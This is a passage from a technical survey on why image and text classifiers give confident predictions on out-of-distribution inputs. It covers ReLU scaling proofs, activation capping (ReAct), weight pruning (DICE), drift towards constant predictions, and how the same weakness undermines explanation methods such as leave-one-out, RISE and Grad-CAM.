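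The oracle results also show that the strict form of the argument is too strong, because in many cases the activations did contain the information needed to recognise outliers and the detectors failed to use it. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated one set of outliers, Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer couldn't choose them without knowing which outliers to expect. In learning many classes, networks evidently also learn some features that could separate outliers from those classes, but the classification task alone can't be used to identify them.

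This view affects which remedies are likely to work. Carter and colleagues recommend ensembles for high-stakes uses because the members rely on different pixels. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains unless the members also learn different features. Li and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that disagreement within an ensemble measures uncertainty about which known class is correct, and that this uncertainty shrinks with more training data even though outliers remain just as possible. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single setting. As they added training data, the range narrowed and the layer became worse at detecting outliers.

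Training on examples of outliers addresses the cause more directly. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a large set of other images, it detected new classes better on most of their tests, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from those images. Its accuracy on familiar classes in a changed style fell by more than 10%. They also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an explicit "other" class whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

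## The view that confidence on outliers comes from scale and noise

Li and colleagues did not identify the feature that made their small network label dogs as trucks, and under the second view there may be no such feature. The gap between the logits can be wide because the input is very large, because a few units respond abnormally strongly, or because many weak responses happen to add up, and none of these requires anything in the input to look like a truck. A mathematical proof supports the first explanation, and measurements inside trained networks support the other two.

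### Why scaling an input drives confidence to 1

The theorem of Hein and colleagues covers networks whose layers multiply by weights, add constants and apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are an affine function of the input:

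$$z(x)=Vx+a$$

A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many patterns. These divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own matrix $V$ and constants $a$. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The result moves outwards along a straight line. It can't leave a convex region and come back later, and there are only finitely many regions to pass through, so beyond some value of $\alpha$ it stays in one region for good. If $v_k$ is the row of that region's matrix for class $k$, the gap between classes $k$ and $j$ is

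$$z_k(\alpha x)-z_j(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)^{\top}x+(a_k-a_j)$$

The second term is fixed and the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The logit of the class with the largest $v_k^{\top}x$ therefore grows relative to the others, and that class's softmax probability tends to 1.

With two classes and no constants, an input with a logit gap of 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.62. Multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 0.99. Scaling can also change the label when there are constants. If they add −1 to the gap, the original input has a gap of −0.5 and is assigned to the other class, while the scaled input has a gap of 4 and keeps the first label with a confidence of 0.98.

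The theorem requires that no two rows of the region's matrix are identical. If the two leading classes had the same row, the gap between their scores would stay constant as the input is scaled up, and neither class's confidence could approach 1. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce identical rows, but they don't prove it impossible. The result also holds only for "almost any" input, because in a vanishingly small share of directions two different rows give the same value.

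Temperature scaling doesn't help, since dividing the logits by a constant only means that $\alpha$ has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Changing the architecture can lower the confidence. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance to the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data, so the softmax alone doesn't cause the high confidence.

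The input's direction still determines the predicted class, so the theorem doesn't rule out all class evidence. In the toy classifier of dogs and cars, an input with a single weak feature at 1 has a score of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.52. Multiplying the input by 50 raises the score to 5 and the confidence to 0.99, although the input still resembles a dog only slightly. In a deep network, even that slight resemblance may be missing, because the outermost region may contain no training images and its matrix may not resemble the ones that classify them.

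### Pixels have a maximum value

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, since pixel values have a fixed maximum and an image can't be scaled without limit. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 28.1 for a house-number classifier. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

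That last result shows that valid images can fool these networks, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Scaling by a factor of 8 and then clipping the pixels to the valid range sets about seven in eight of them to full brightness. This produces a new, nearly white image, and the network's response to it has little to do with how its outputs grow as an input is scaled up.

Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They made half of each training batch blurred noise and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on it. In a stricter version, they first altered the noise to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks.

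| Test images | Standard training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

None of the networks were trained on house numbers, yet training on noise removed most of their confidence on these images. It had no effect on their confidence on classrooms or the everyday objects of CIFAR-100. A single explanation for all confidence on outliers therefore looks unlikely. Perhaps house numbers and blurred noise affect a network in similar ways, while confidence on photographs of new objects has another source, such as the class-defining features of the first view. The experiment didn't examine the networks' internals, so it can't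 identify either source.

### Other uncertainty measures stop responding too

Non-image data often have no such ceiling. A laboratory value in a patient's record can be extremely high because of severe illness or a unit error. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, therefore studied what happens when one input feature grows and the rest stay the same. The input again eventually stays in a single region. If that region's matrix has no zero entries, so that the growing feature affects every logit, the predicted probabilities stop changing. If the feature also has a different weight for each class, confidence tends to 1.

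Their main result extends this to methods that average several predictions, either from an ensemble or from one network run repeatedly with random units switched off. Researchers use various measures to turn such a set of predictions into an uncertainty estimate. Class variance is the spread of the members' probabilities, and predictive entropy is the entropy $H$ of their average. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that the members have individually, and what is left is their disagreement:

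$$I=H\!\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} p^{(i)}\right]-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} H\!\left[p^{(i)}\right]$$

Under the same condition on every member, Ulmer and Cinà prove that all three measures settle at a fixed level as the feature grows.

The theorem shows that uncertainty eventually stops rising with distance, but a diverse ensemble may still be uncertain about distant inputs. Suppose five networks each become fully confident about a patient. If all five predict "ill", both the predictive entropy and the mutual information are zero. If three predict "ill" and two predict "healthy", both measures are 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two classes, and a detector could flag the patient.

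Ulmer and Cinà's experiments fit this view. On a synthetic dataset of two half-moons, they found large areas of constant uncertainty for most methods, though the pattern was less clear for an ensemble trained to be diverse. They didn't test the theorem on real data, and it doesn't cover categorical inputs. They also leave open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU common in language models.

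### A few units with very large activations

Pixel values are bounded, but ReLU activations have no built-in maximum. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) recorded the activations just before the logits in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The mean activation over ImageNet images was about the same for every unit. For iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals from categories absent from ImageNet, the means varied widely across units, and some were far above the rest.

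Their remedy is to cap every activation $h_j$ at a limit $c$ and then compute the logits as usual:

$$\bar h_j(x)=\min\bigl(h_j(x),\,c\bigr)$$

They set $c$ at the 90th percentile of activations on ordinary images, which was 1.0 in this network. This cap lowered the energy score's average FPR95 over four sets of outliers from 58.4% to 31.4%. With the cap at the 99th percentile, the FPR95 was 44.6%. At the 65th it was 74.6%, worse than with no cap, presumably because a cap that low also removes much of the evidence in ordinary images.

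To explain why the cap affects outliers more, Sun and colleagues modelled an activation as a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, cut off at zero. A parameter $\epsilon$ controls its asymmetry, with negative values giving a longer tail of high activations. With $k=(c-\mu)/\bigl(\sigma(1-\epsilon)\bigr)$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ as the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the cap lowers the average activation by

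$$(1-\epsilon)^2\,\sigma\,\phi(k)-(1-\epsilon)(c-\mu)\bigl(1-\Phi(k)\bigr)$$

With a centre of 0.5 and a cap of 1, the cap lowers the mean of a symmetric curve by 0.04 if the spread is 0.5, and by 0.20 if the spread is doubled. Adding a long upper tail to the wider curve, with $\epsilon=-0.4$, raises the loss to 0.48. Outliers have both the wider spread and the longer tail, so the cap lowers their mean more.

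Sun and colleagues suspect batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit by its mean and variance over the training set. These statistics don't fit outliers, which could inflate some units' activations. When they recalculated the statistics on a batch of outliers, the abnormal peaks disappeared and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for the cap. But this test depends on knowing that every image in the batch is an outlier, which a working detector wouldn't know. Batch normalisation also can't be the whole cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalisation had abnormal activations on outliers too, and the cap also helped there.

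The cap helped softmax confidence much less than it helped energy. The FPR95 for confidence fell only from 67.0% to 58.3%. This is probably because the large activations mostly raise the overall level of the logits, which affects energy but not confidence. If so, the large activations explain why outliers get energy scores typical of familiar inputs better than they explain why the softmax is overconfident.

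### Many faint contributions

Sun and Li (*DICE*, 2021) looked at the opposite pattern, in which no single unit stands out. They calculated each unit's average contribution to each class on the training set. Dietterich and Guyer compared this same quantity with the contributions on new objects.

In a CIFAR-10 network, only some of the units contributed to the "airplane" logit for images of airplanes. Images of house numbers produced erratic contributions from many other units as well. DICE keeps the weights with the largest average contributions, sets the others to zero, and computes the energy from the resulting logits.

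The mathematical argument concerns variance. If the contributions are independent and DICE drops $t$ of them, with variances $\sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_t^2$, the variance of the logit falls by their sum:

$$\operatorname{Var}[z_k]-\operatorname{Var}[z_k^{\text{DICE}}]=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\sigma_j^2$$

Random noise is as likely to lower a logit as to raise it, but detector scores depend mostly on the largest logit. With a thousand classes and independent noise of equal size, the largest noise term is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Noise alone can therefore make an outlier score like a familiar input, and removing the noise lowers the largest logit.

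On ImageNet, Sun and Li dropped 70% of the weights. Dropping the same share at random gave an average FPR95 of 76.3%, so the improvement depends on which weights are dropped. The table compares the percentages of outliers accepted with DICE and with the cap from ReAct, both using the energy score.

| Outliers | Energy alone | With cap | With DICE | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.7 | 20.4 | 25.6 | 18.6 |
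| SUN scenes | 59.3 | 24.2 | 35.2 | 25.5 |
| Places scenes | 64.9 | 33.9 | 46.5 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 53.7 | 47.3 | 31.7 | 28.1 |
| Average | 58.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 27.3 |

The toy classifier shows why the two methods can catch different outliers. The cap lowers the confidence on outlier C, the image with excessive fur, but not on outlier B, the texture. DICE would do the reverse. It would keep the fur weight because fur contributes a lot on ordinary dogs. It would drop the forty weak features because each contributes at most 0.1 on ordinary images. Neither method would catch the cow on grass, whose features have large weights and ordinary strengths. The real results agree with the toy example in one respect, since DICE beat the cap only on textures among the outliers in the table.

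DICE also supports part of the first view. Sun and Li say that DICE strengthens Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, because it detects outliers better by relying on each class's main features. Noise from other units evidently makes outliers look more familiar than those features alone would.

### Are the large activations really noise?

A strong activation may be strong evidence for a class, and the averages in ReAct can't rule this out. A unit that responds strongly to only one of ImageNet's classes has a modest average over the whole set. A narrower collection, such as photographs of wildlife, could repeatedly activate the same few class-defining units and produce high peaks in the average. The cap works equally well as a detector under either explanation.

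High activation peaks on outliers seem to contradict the smaller activation norms that Dietterich and Guyer described for new classes, and that *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* also reports. Both findings can be true. A hundred units at 0.5 form a vector of length 5, while four units at 2 and ninety-six at zero form one of length 4. The second vector is shorter but has higher peaks, so capping activations at a value between 0.5 and 2 would shorten only that vector.

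Capping helps in fewer cases than the earlier ImageNet results suggested. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tested it on a CIFAR-10 network trained for the highest possible accuracy, and the energy score's average AUROC fell from 94.5% to 93.5%. On ImageNet, with carefully chosen new classes as the outliers, the AUROC on the harder set was 75.0% with or without the cap. The best limit also differed between sets of outliers, and capping has given weak results on vision transformers. Abnormally large activations may therefore be a problem mainly for certain networks and for outliers such as scenery, which differ from the training images in appearance as well as content.

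In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) object more generally to the emphasis on extreme inputs. They attribute confident errors on outliers less to extrapolation than to overlap in feature space. In extrapolation, an outlier produces activations far from any that occurred in training, as in the theorem. In overlap, its activations lie among those of ordinary images, as they did when Li and colleagues' network confused dogs with cats. An overlapping outlier has logits of ordinary size, so a cap would remove nothing. If overlap is the more common cause, as Pearce and colleagues argue, most confident errors resemble the cow on grass more than the input with excessive fur.

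### Predictions that drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2024), Kang, Setlur and colleagues dispute that strange inputs generally get more extreme predictions. They hypothesise that as inputs become stranger, predictions approach the *optimal constant solution*, the output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this output equals the class proportions in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 0.1 for each.

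They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with several architectures and three training losses. To measure how strange a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training data. The average probability it gave to the correct origin was the score, with 0.5 for indistinguishable sets and 1 for perfectly separable ones. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant, which for classifiers was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

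$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y\mid x_i)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{const}}(y)\bigr)$$

The stranger the test set, the closer the predictions generally were to the constant.

Measurements inside the networks suggest a mechanism. A layer multiplies its input activations by weights and adds constants that don't depend on the input. Strange inputs produced activations that lay partly outside the directions to which the weights respond, so the products shrank. This effect grew from layer to layer, and the constants came to dominate the output. Kang and colleagues calculated that a late layer's constants would by themselves produce an output close to the optimal constant solution. The same shrinking appeared in a ResNet-50 tested on sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet classes, and in small networks with and without normalisation.

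This is consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem. In the two-class case without constants, the logit gap is $\alpha s$, where $s$ depends on the content of the input and $\alpha$ on its size. Kang and colleagues made the content more unusual while keeping the size ordinary, which tends to reduce $s$. With $s=0.05$, an input at its original size gets a confidence of only 0.51, but scaling it up by a factor of 100 still raises the confidence to 0.99. For bounded images, the reduction in $s$ is usually more relevant than the effect of scaling.

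Drifting towards a constant prediction can also be useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, the optimal constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards these values on strange images should abstain. These networks did abstain more often as the images became stranger, and they earned higher rewards than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained.

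Networks can still be overconfident despite this trend. Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.83 on noise, which is lower than its 0.95 on ordinary images but far above 0.1. Averages over a test set can also hide a minority of very confident predictions. Kang and colleagues' study covers only changes that leave the correct answers the same, such as blurred photographs or reviews by new customers, so it provides little evidence about objects from new classes. For the reviews, they kept only those the network had misclassified, and a network tends to be less confident about its mistakes anyway. Their strangeness score also counts a set containing only one familiar kind of image as strange, because such a set is easy to tell from the full training data.

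Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digits altered to cause misclassification produced larger activations than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when a network estimated people's ages from photographs of faces with added specks of impulse noise, although blurring the faces had the expected effect. The more specks a photograph had, the older the network judged the person to be. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise acted on the same feature that the network uses to judge ordinary faces.

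## The view that confidence and explanations share the same weakness

Kang and colleagues suspected that the age-estimating network had mistaken specks of noise for wrinkles, but they never confirmed it. An engineer might try to check this with a map of the pixels that raised the estimate. According to the third view, such a map may be no more trustworthy than the estimate. Most explanation methods alter an input and measure how much the confidence, or a logit behind it, changes. If the confidence stays high when it should fall, the explanation will be wrong too.

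### Removing words until almost nothing is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, demonstrated the problem on text. The usual measure, leave-one-out, scores a word by how far the confidence falls without it. If $f(y\mid x)$ is the network's probability for its original answer $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without word $i$, then

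$$\text{importance}(i)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Feng and colleagues used this measure to find the lowest-scoring words, although people normally use it to find the highest-scoring ones. Their algorithm, input reduction, deletes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats as long as the answer stays the same. To save time, they estimated the scores from gradients, which picked the same words as testing each one. They also let the search try any of the five lowest-scoring words at each step, to find the shortest input that kept the answer. The procedure resembles Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient pixels, but its stopping rule depends on the answer instead of a confidence threshold.

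In one example, a network had to answer a question from a paragraph about two football teams. The Panthers had practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The network gave the correct answer, Stanford, at every step shown here. The last two columns give its confidence in the first and last words of the answer.

| Word removed | Question that remains | First word | Last word |
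|---|---|---|---|
| none | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

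The word "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, even though nobody can tell which team the question is about without it. When another question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", was reduced to the single word "did", the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues ran the algorithm on three tasks, using networks that predate today's language models. The first was this kind of reading comprehension. In the second, the network judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it answered questions about photographs. They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in the second task, and left the paragraph, first sentence or photograph intact. The shortened inputs averaged 2.3, 1.5 and 2.3 words, respectively. Confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third.

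People could no longer do most of the tasks. The table gives crowd workers' accuracy in per cent (for reading comprehension, a score based on word overlap). The last column shows the results after Feng and colleagues retrained the networks.

| Task | Full input | Shortened input | Shortened input, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Sentence pairs: follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
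| Sentence pairs: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| Sentence pairs: contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about photographs | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

When the workers had to choose between these inputs and ones shortened at random to the same length, they split almost evenly.

The retraining used the shortened inputs as examples on which the network should be unsure. With $\mathcal D$ as the ordinary training examples, $\tilde{\mathcal D}$ as the shortened ones and $H$ as entropy, it maximised

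$$\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x\in\tilde{\mathcal D}}H\bigl(f(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The average shortened question in reading comprehension grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, but the other two tasks gained less than one word each. The Tesla question now stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Retraining on randomly shortened inputs had no such benefit, so the network had to see the particular inputs that had fooled it.

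Some of this confidence has a basis. A network trained only on answerable questions can learn which phrases in a paragraph tend to be answers, and the paragraph was still in the input. In the sentence task, some single words are statistical evidence of a contradiction, because the people who wrote the dataset's contradictions often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping". When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened sentence pairs to a network with a different design, it gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. This agreement fits the first view quite well, since both networks apparently learned the same shortcuts from the data. Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets, however, rarely transferred between networks.

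As Feng and colleagues point out, leave-one-out's low score for "Broncos" is correct because the network ignores the word, and an attentive engineer would notice this. The method fails when a problem appears only after several deletions, because it tests one deletion at a time. Its scores can also change abruptly. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, deleting one supposedly irrelevant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

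### Counting neighbours instead of using confidence

If confidence is the weak point, a different measure might give better explanations. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used one called conformity. They stored each training example's activations in several layers. For a new input, they found the 75 training examples with the most similar activations in each layer and calculated the share that belonged to the predicted class. They then ran leave-one-out as before, but measured the fall in conformity rather than in confidence.

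The neighbours also replaced the softmax in choosing the class, with almost no loss of accuracy. On film reviews, a recurrent network scored 86.6% with neighbours and 86.7% with softmax. The explanations became more selective. In review sentences averaging about 20 words, leave-one-out highlighted an average of 5.8 words with confidence and 3.7 with conformity. Wallace and colleagues also tested phrases such as "terribly impressive", where a usually negative word strengthens praise. Across 66 such sentences, the average rank of "terribly" was 1.7 with confidence, where 1 is the most negative word, and 7.9 with conformity. Temperature scaling did not help, because it lowers confidence on full and shortened sentences alike.

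Conformity can miss important words too. If a review praises a film in four ways, removing one of them hardly changes the neighbours, so there may be no word with a high score. The comparison with confidence is less clear than it looks. Wallace and colleagues judged the explanations mainly by whether they matched a human reading, but a softmax network may really treat "terribly" as negative. If so, the map based on confidence describes the network accurately, and the more sensible map describes the nearest-neighbour classifier that replaced it.

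The experiments did not include objects or topics from new classes, which would be a harder test. Conformity relies on the network's learned activations, which can place an outlier among familiar examples. The dogs that Li and colleagues' network could not separate from cats would mostly have cats as their nearest neighbours, so their conformity would be high. Replacing the softmax therefore removes one source of error but does not correct errors in the learned representation.

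### Explanations that depend on altered inputs

Leave-one-out has another problem, whichever score it uses. Removing a word from a sentence or covering part of a photograph with a grey patch may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Even the explanation of an ordinary prediction then depends on how the network treats outliers, which is the behaviour in dispute. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) calls the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they violate what people expect an explanation to convey.

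The dependence is easy to see in RISE, a method that covers an image with thousands of random masks. If $M_j$ is a mask that leaves some of the image visible and $p_j$ is the probability of the class under that mask, the importance map is

$$S=\sum_j p_j\,M_j$$

If a network stays confident whatever the mask hides, it gives every mask a similar weight, so the map shows little more than the average mask. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, found this in about 7% of images.

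Their repair multiplies each probability by an inlier score $s_j$, so that masked images that look unlike the training data count for less:

$$S^{+}=\sum_j p_j\,s_j\,M_j$$

A second network computes the score by measuring how closely the image's features match those of some class. Qiu and colleagues scale the result so that a completely grey image gets 0 and the unmasked image gets 1. Training the second network on four graphics processors took 68 minutes for PASCAL VOC and 144 hours for the much larger ImageNet.

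One standard test deletes an image's pixels, starting with the most important, and averages the network's probability as they are removed. A lower average is better. The repair improved the result slightly on ImageNet, from 0.116 to 0.113 with a ResNet-50, but worsened it on PASCAL VOC, from 0.187 to 0.212. Qiu and colleagues prefer a version of the test that also multiplies the probabilities by inlier scores, and the repaired maps did better on both datasets in that version. This is weak support, because the repaired maps were made using the same scores. In a separate study, 39 people clearly preferred the repaired maps, although the researchers had chosen images on which the two methods visibly differed.

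The repair is least suited to confident outliers, because it assumes that the unmasked image is a perfect example of ordinary data and so gives them an inlier score of 1 by definition. It can also change what a map means. In the sliding-patch version, a patch's importance is the original probability minus the product of the new probability and the inlier score. If a patch over empty sky leaves the probability at 0.9 but lowers the inlier score to 0.8, the sky gets an importance of 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18, although the network's prediction did not depend on it.

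Other researchers fill the masked region with realistic content from a generative model. Qiu and colleagues object that this is slow and doesn't guarantee an ordinary image. Engineers can also train the network on masked inputs, as Carter and colleagues did with input dropout, but this changes the network they want to explain.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, take the strictest position. They define an attribution as valid only if it comes from unmodified data. This excludes LIME, which fits a simple model to random variations of an input. It also excludes the common form of SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features and fills in the missing ones with values from other examples. A form of SHAP that retrains the classifier for every subset of features meets the definition,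 but with 16 features it would need about 65,000 classifiers.

Their own method, DFAX, never runs the classifier on an artificial input. It collects the classifier's predictions for a real dataset and compares how common a feature's value is in the predicted class and in the others:

$$\text{score}(s)=p(x_s\mid\text{predicted class})-p(x_s\mid\text{other classes})$$

Li and Ting's DFAX can show which values are typical of a class, but it considers one feature at a time and uses only predicted labels, so it can't explain why the confidence is 0.99 instead of 0.6. It avoids artificial outliers but can't explain real ones, because its definition requires the input to come from the same distribution as the data. For example, the toy classifier's image with excessive fur has a fur value of 4, which is almost unknown in both classes. Both probabilities are therefore close to zero, and fur gets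 a score near zero even though it alone produces the confidence.

### Changing the logits without changing the prediction

Explanations that use only gradients need no masked inputs, but many of them target a logit, and this creates a different problem. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding any function $g(x)$ of the input to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. With $\tilde z_k(x)=z_k(x)+g(x)$,

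$$\tilde p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_k(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}=p_k(x)$$

The gradient of each logit does change, and so does the energy:

$$\nabla\tilde z_k(x)=\nabla z_k(x)+\nabla g(x),\qquad \tilde E(x)=E(x)-g(x)$$

If $g$ equals 10, logits of 4 and 1 become 14 and 11. The confidence stays at 0.95, but the energy falls from about −4.05 to −14.05, so an energy-based detector would treat the image as far more familiar unless its threshold fell too.

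Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit may reveal nothing about how a network tells classes apart. If the toy classifier's dog logit is the score $d$ and its car logit is zero, adding $5\cdot\text{sky}$ to both makes the gradient of the dog logit 5 for sky and 3 for snout. A map of that gradient would mark sky as the main evidence for a dog, even though the classifier's confidence doesn't depend on sky.

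Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Then they ran Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heatmap of the regions that support a class. The heatmaps for a football, a maze and a dog moved to the top-left corner when Grad-CAM targeted a logit, but did not change when it targeted the softmax probability. More training wouldn't remove the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which the alteration doesn't change.

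Lerma and Lucas altered their network on purpose. In networks that nobody has tampered with, logit gradients often pick out the right object, and energy detects many outliers, so something must keep the level of the logits from being arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that training happens to make the logits behave like a model of the data. On this reading,

$$p(x,k)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant, and the gradient of a logit shows what would make the image more typical of class $k$. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with an extra term that brings this implied distribution closer to the real one. The gradients became more informative, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Weakening the match had the opposite effect on the gradients.

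Summing over the classes gives $p(x)=e^{-E(x)}/Z$, so energy is the negative logarithm of the same implied distribution, apart from a constant. A logit map and an energy score may therefore agree because both depend on how typical an image looks, and their agreement is poor evidence that either is right. This also weakens some of the evidence for the first view, because some of the contributions that Dietterich and Guyer measured could raise every logit equally. Contributions that did so would explain why the detector scores an object as familiar, but not its softmax confidence.

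The shift doesn't affect an attribution if its target stays the same when every logit changes by the same amount. The softmax probability, the training loss and the gap between two logits all meet this condition. Leave-one-out and input reduction are also unaffected because they measure probabilities, as is conformity, which doesn't use logits. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests based on deleting pixels measure changes in probability or accuracy. They also warn that gradients of the loss can differ widely between two networks whose losses are similar.

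Probabilities have a drawback too, since their gradients shrink when the network is confident. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the softmax multiplies the gradient of the target logit by $p_k(1-p_k)$. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.048 at 0.95 and 0.001 at 0.999, so the signal is weakest on the most overconfident predictions. The log-odds of the class avoid both problems:

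$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=z_k-\log\sum_{j\ne k}e^{z_j}$$

Adding $g$ to every logit leaves this quantity unchanged, and its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is always 1.

The choice of target varies between studies. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM-type methods tended to work better on probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path worked better on logits. Two maps of the same prediction may disagree simply because they explain different targets.

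### Withholding explanations when the model lacks data

Some researchers accept that explanations fail together with predictions and try to predict when this will happen. They separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from classes that overlap in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user instead that the model lacked training on such cases. The evidence for this approach is mainly examples, such as a glass sample that lay far from the training data on the two measurements that SHAP ranked highest.

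Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested the idea more thoroughly, with four datasets of numerical measurements and five types of model. In their main experiments they estimated epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between the trees of a random forest, then added noise to each input and measured how stable the ranking of important features was. On the three datasets large enough for the comparison, SHAP rankings were most stable for the third of inputs with the lowest uncertainty, slightly less stable for the middle third, and far less stable for the third with the highest.

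They counted an explanation as stable if the rank correlation between the versions before and after the noise was at least 0.7. The table shows the effect of withholding explanations for the more uncertain half of the inputs. Its first column of figures follows from the precision and recall they report.

| Dataset | Stable if all are shown (%) | Stable among those shown (%) | Stable explanations kept (%) |
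|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64.5 | 73.5 | 57.0 |
| Dry beans | 81.1 | 99.6 | 61.4 |
| Rice | 87.7 | 100 | 57.0 |

Withholding half the explanations of the rice data removed every unstable one, but it also removed 43% of the stable ones. The wine data was harder because its quality labels are subjective and the uncertainty scores varied less between inputs. When Mikriukov and colleagues used LIME with a neural network on the wine data, the average stability fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725. The saving in computation is more dependable. LIME needed 5,000 runs of the network per explanation and the uncertainty estimate needed only 50, so skipping half the explanations nearly halved the number of runs.

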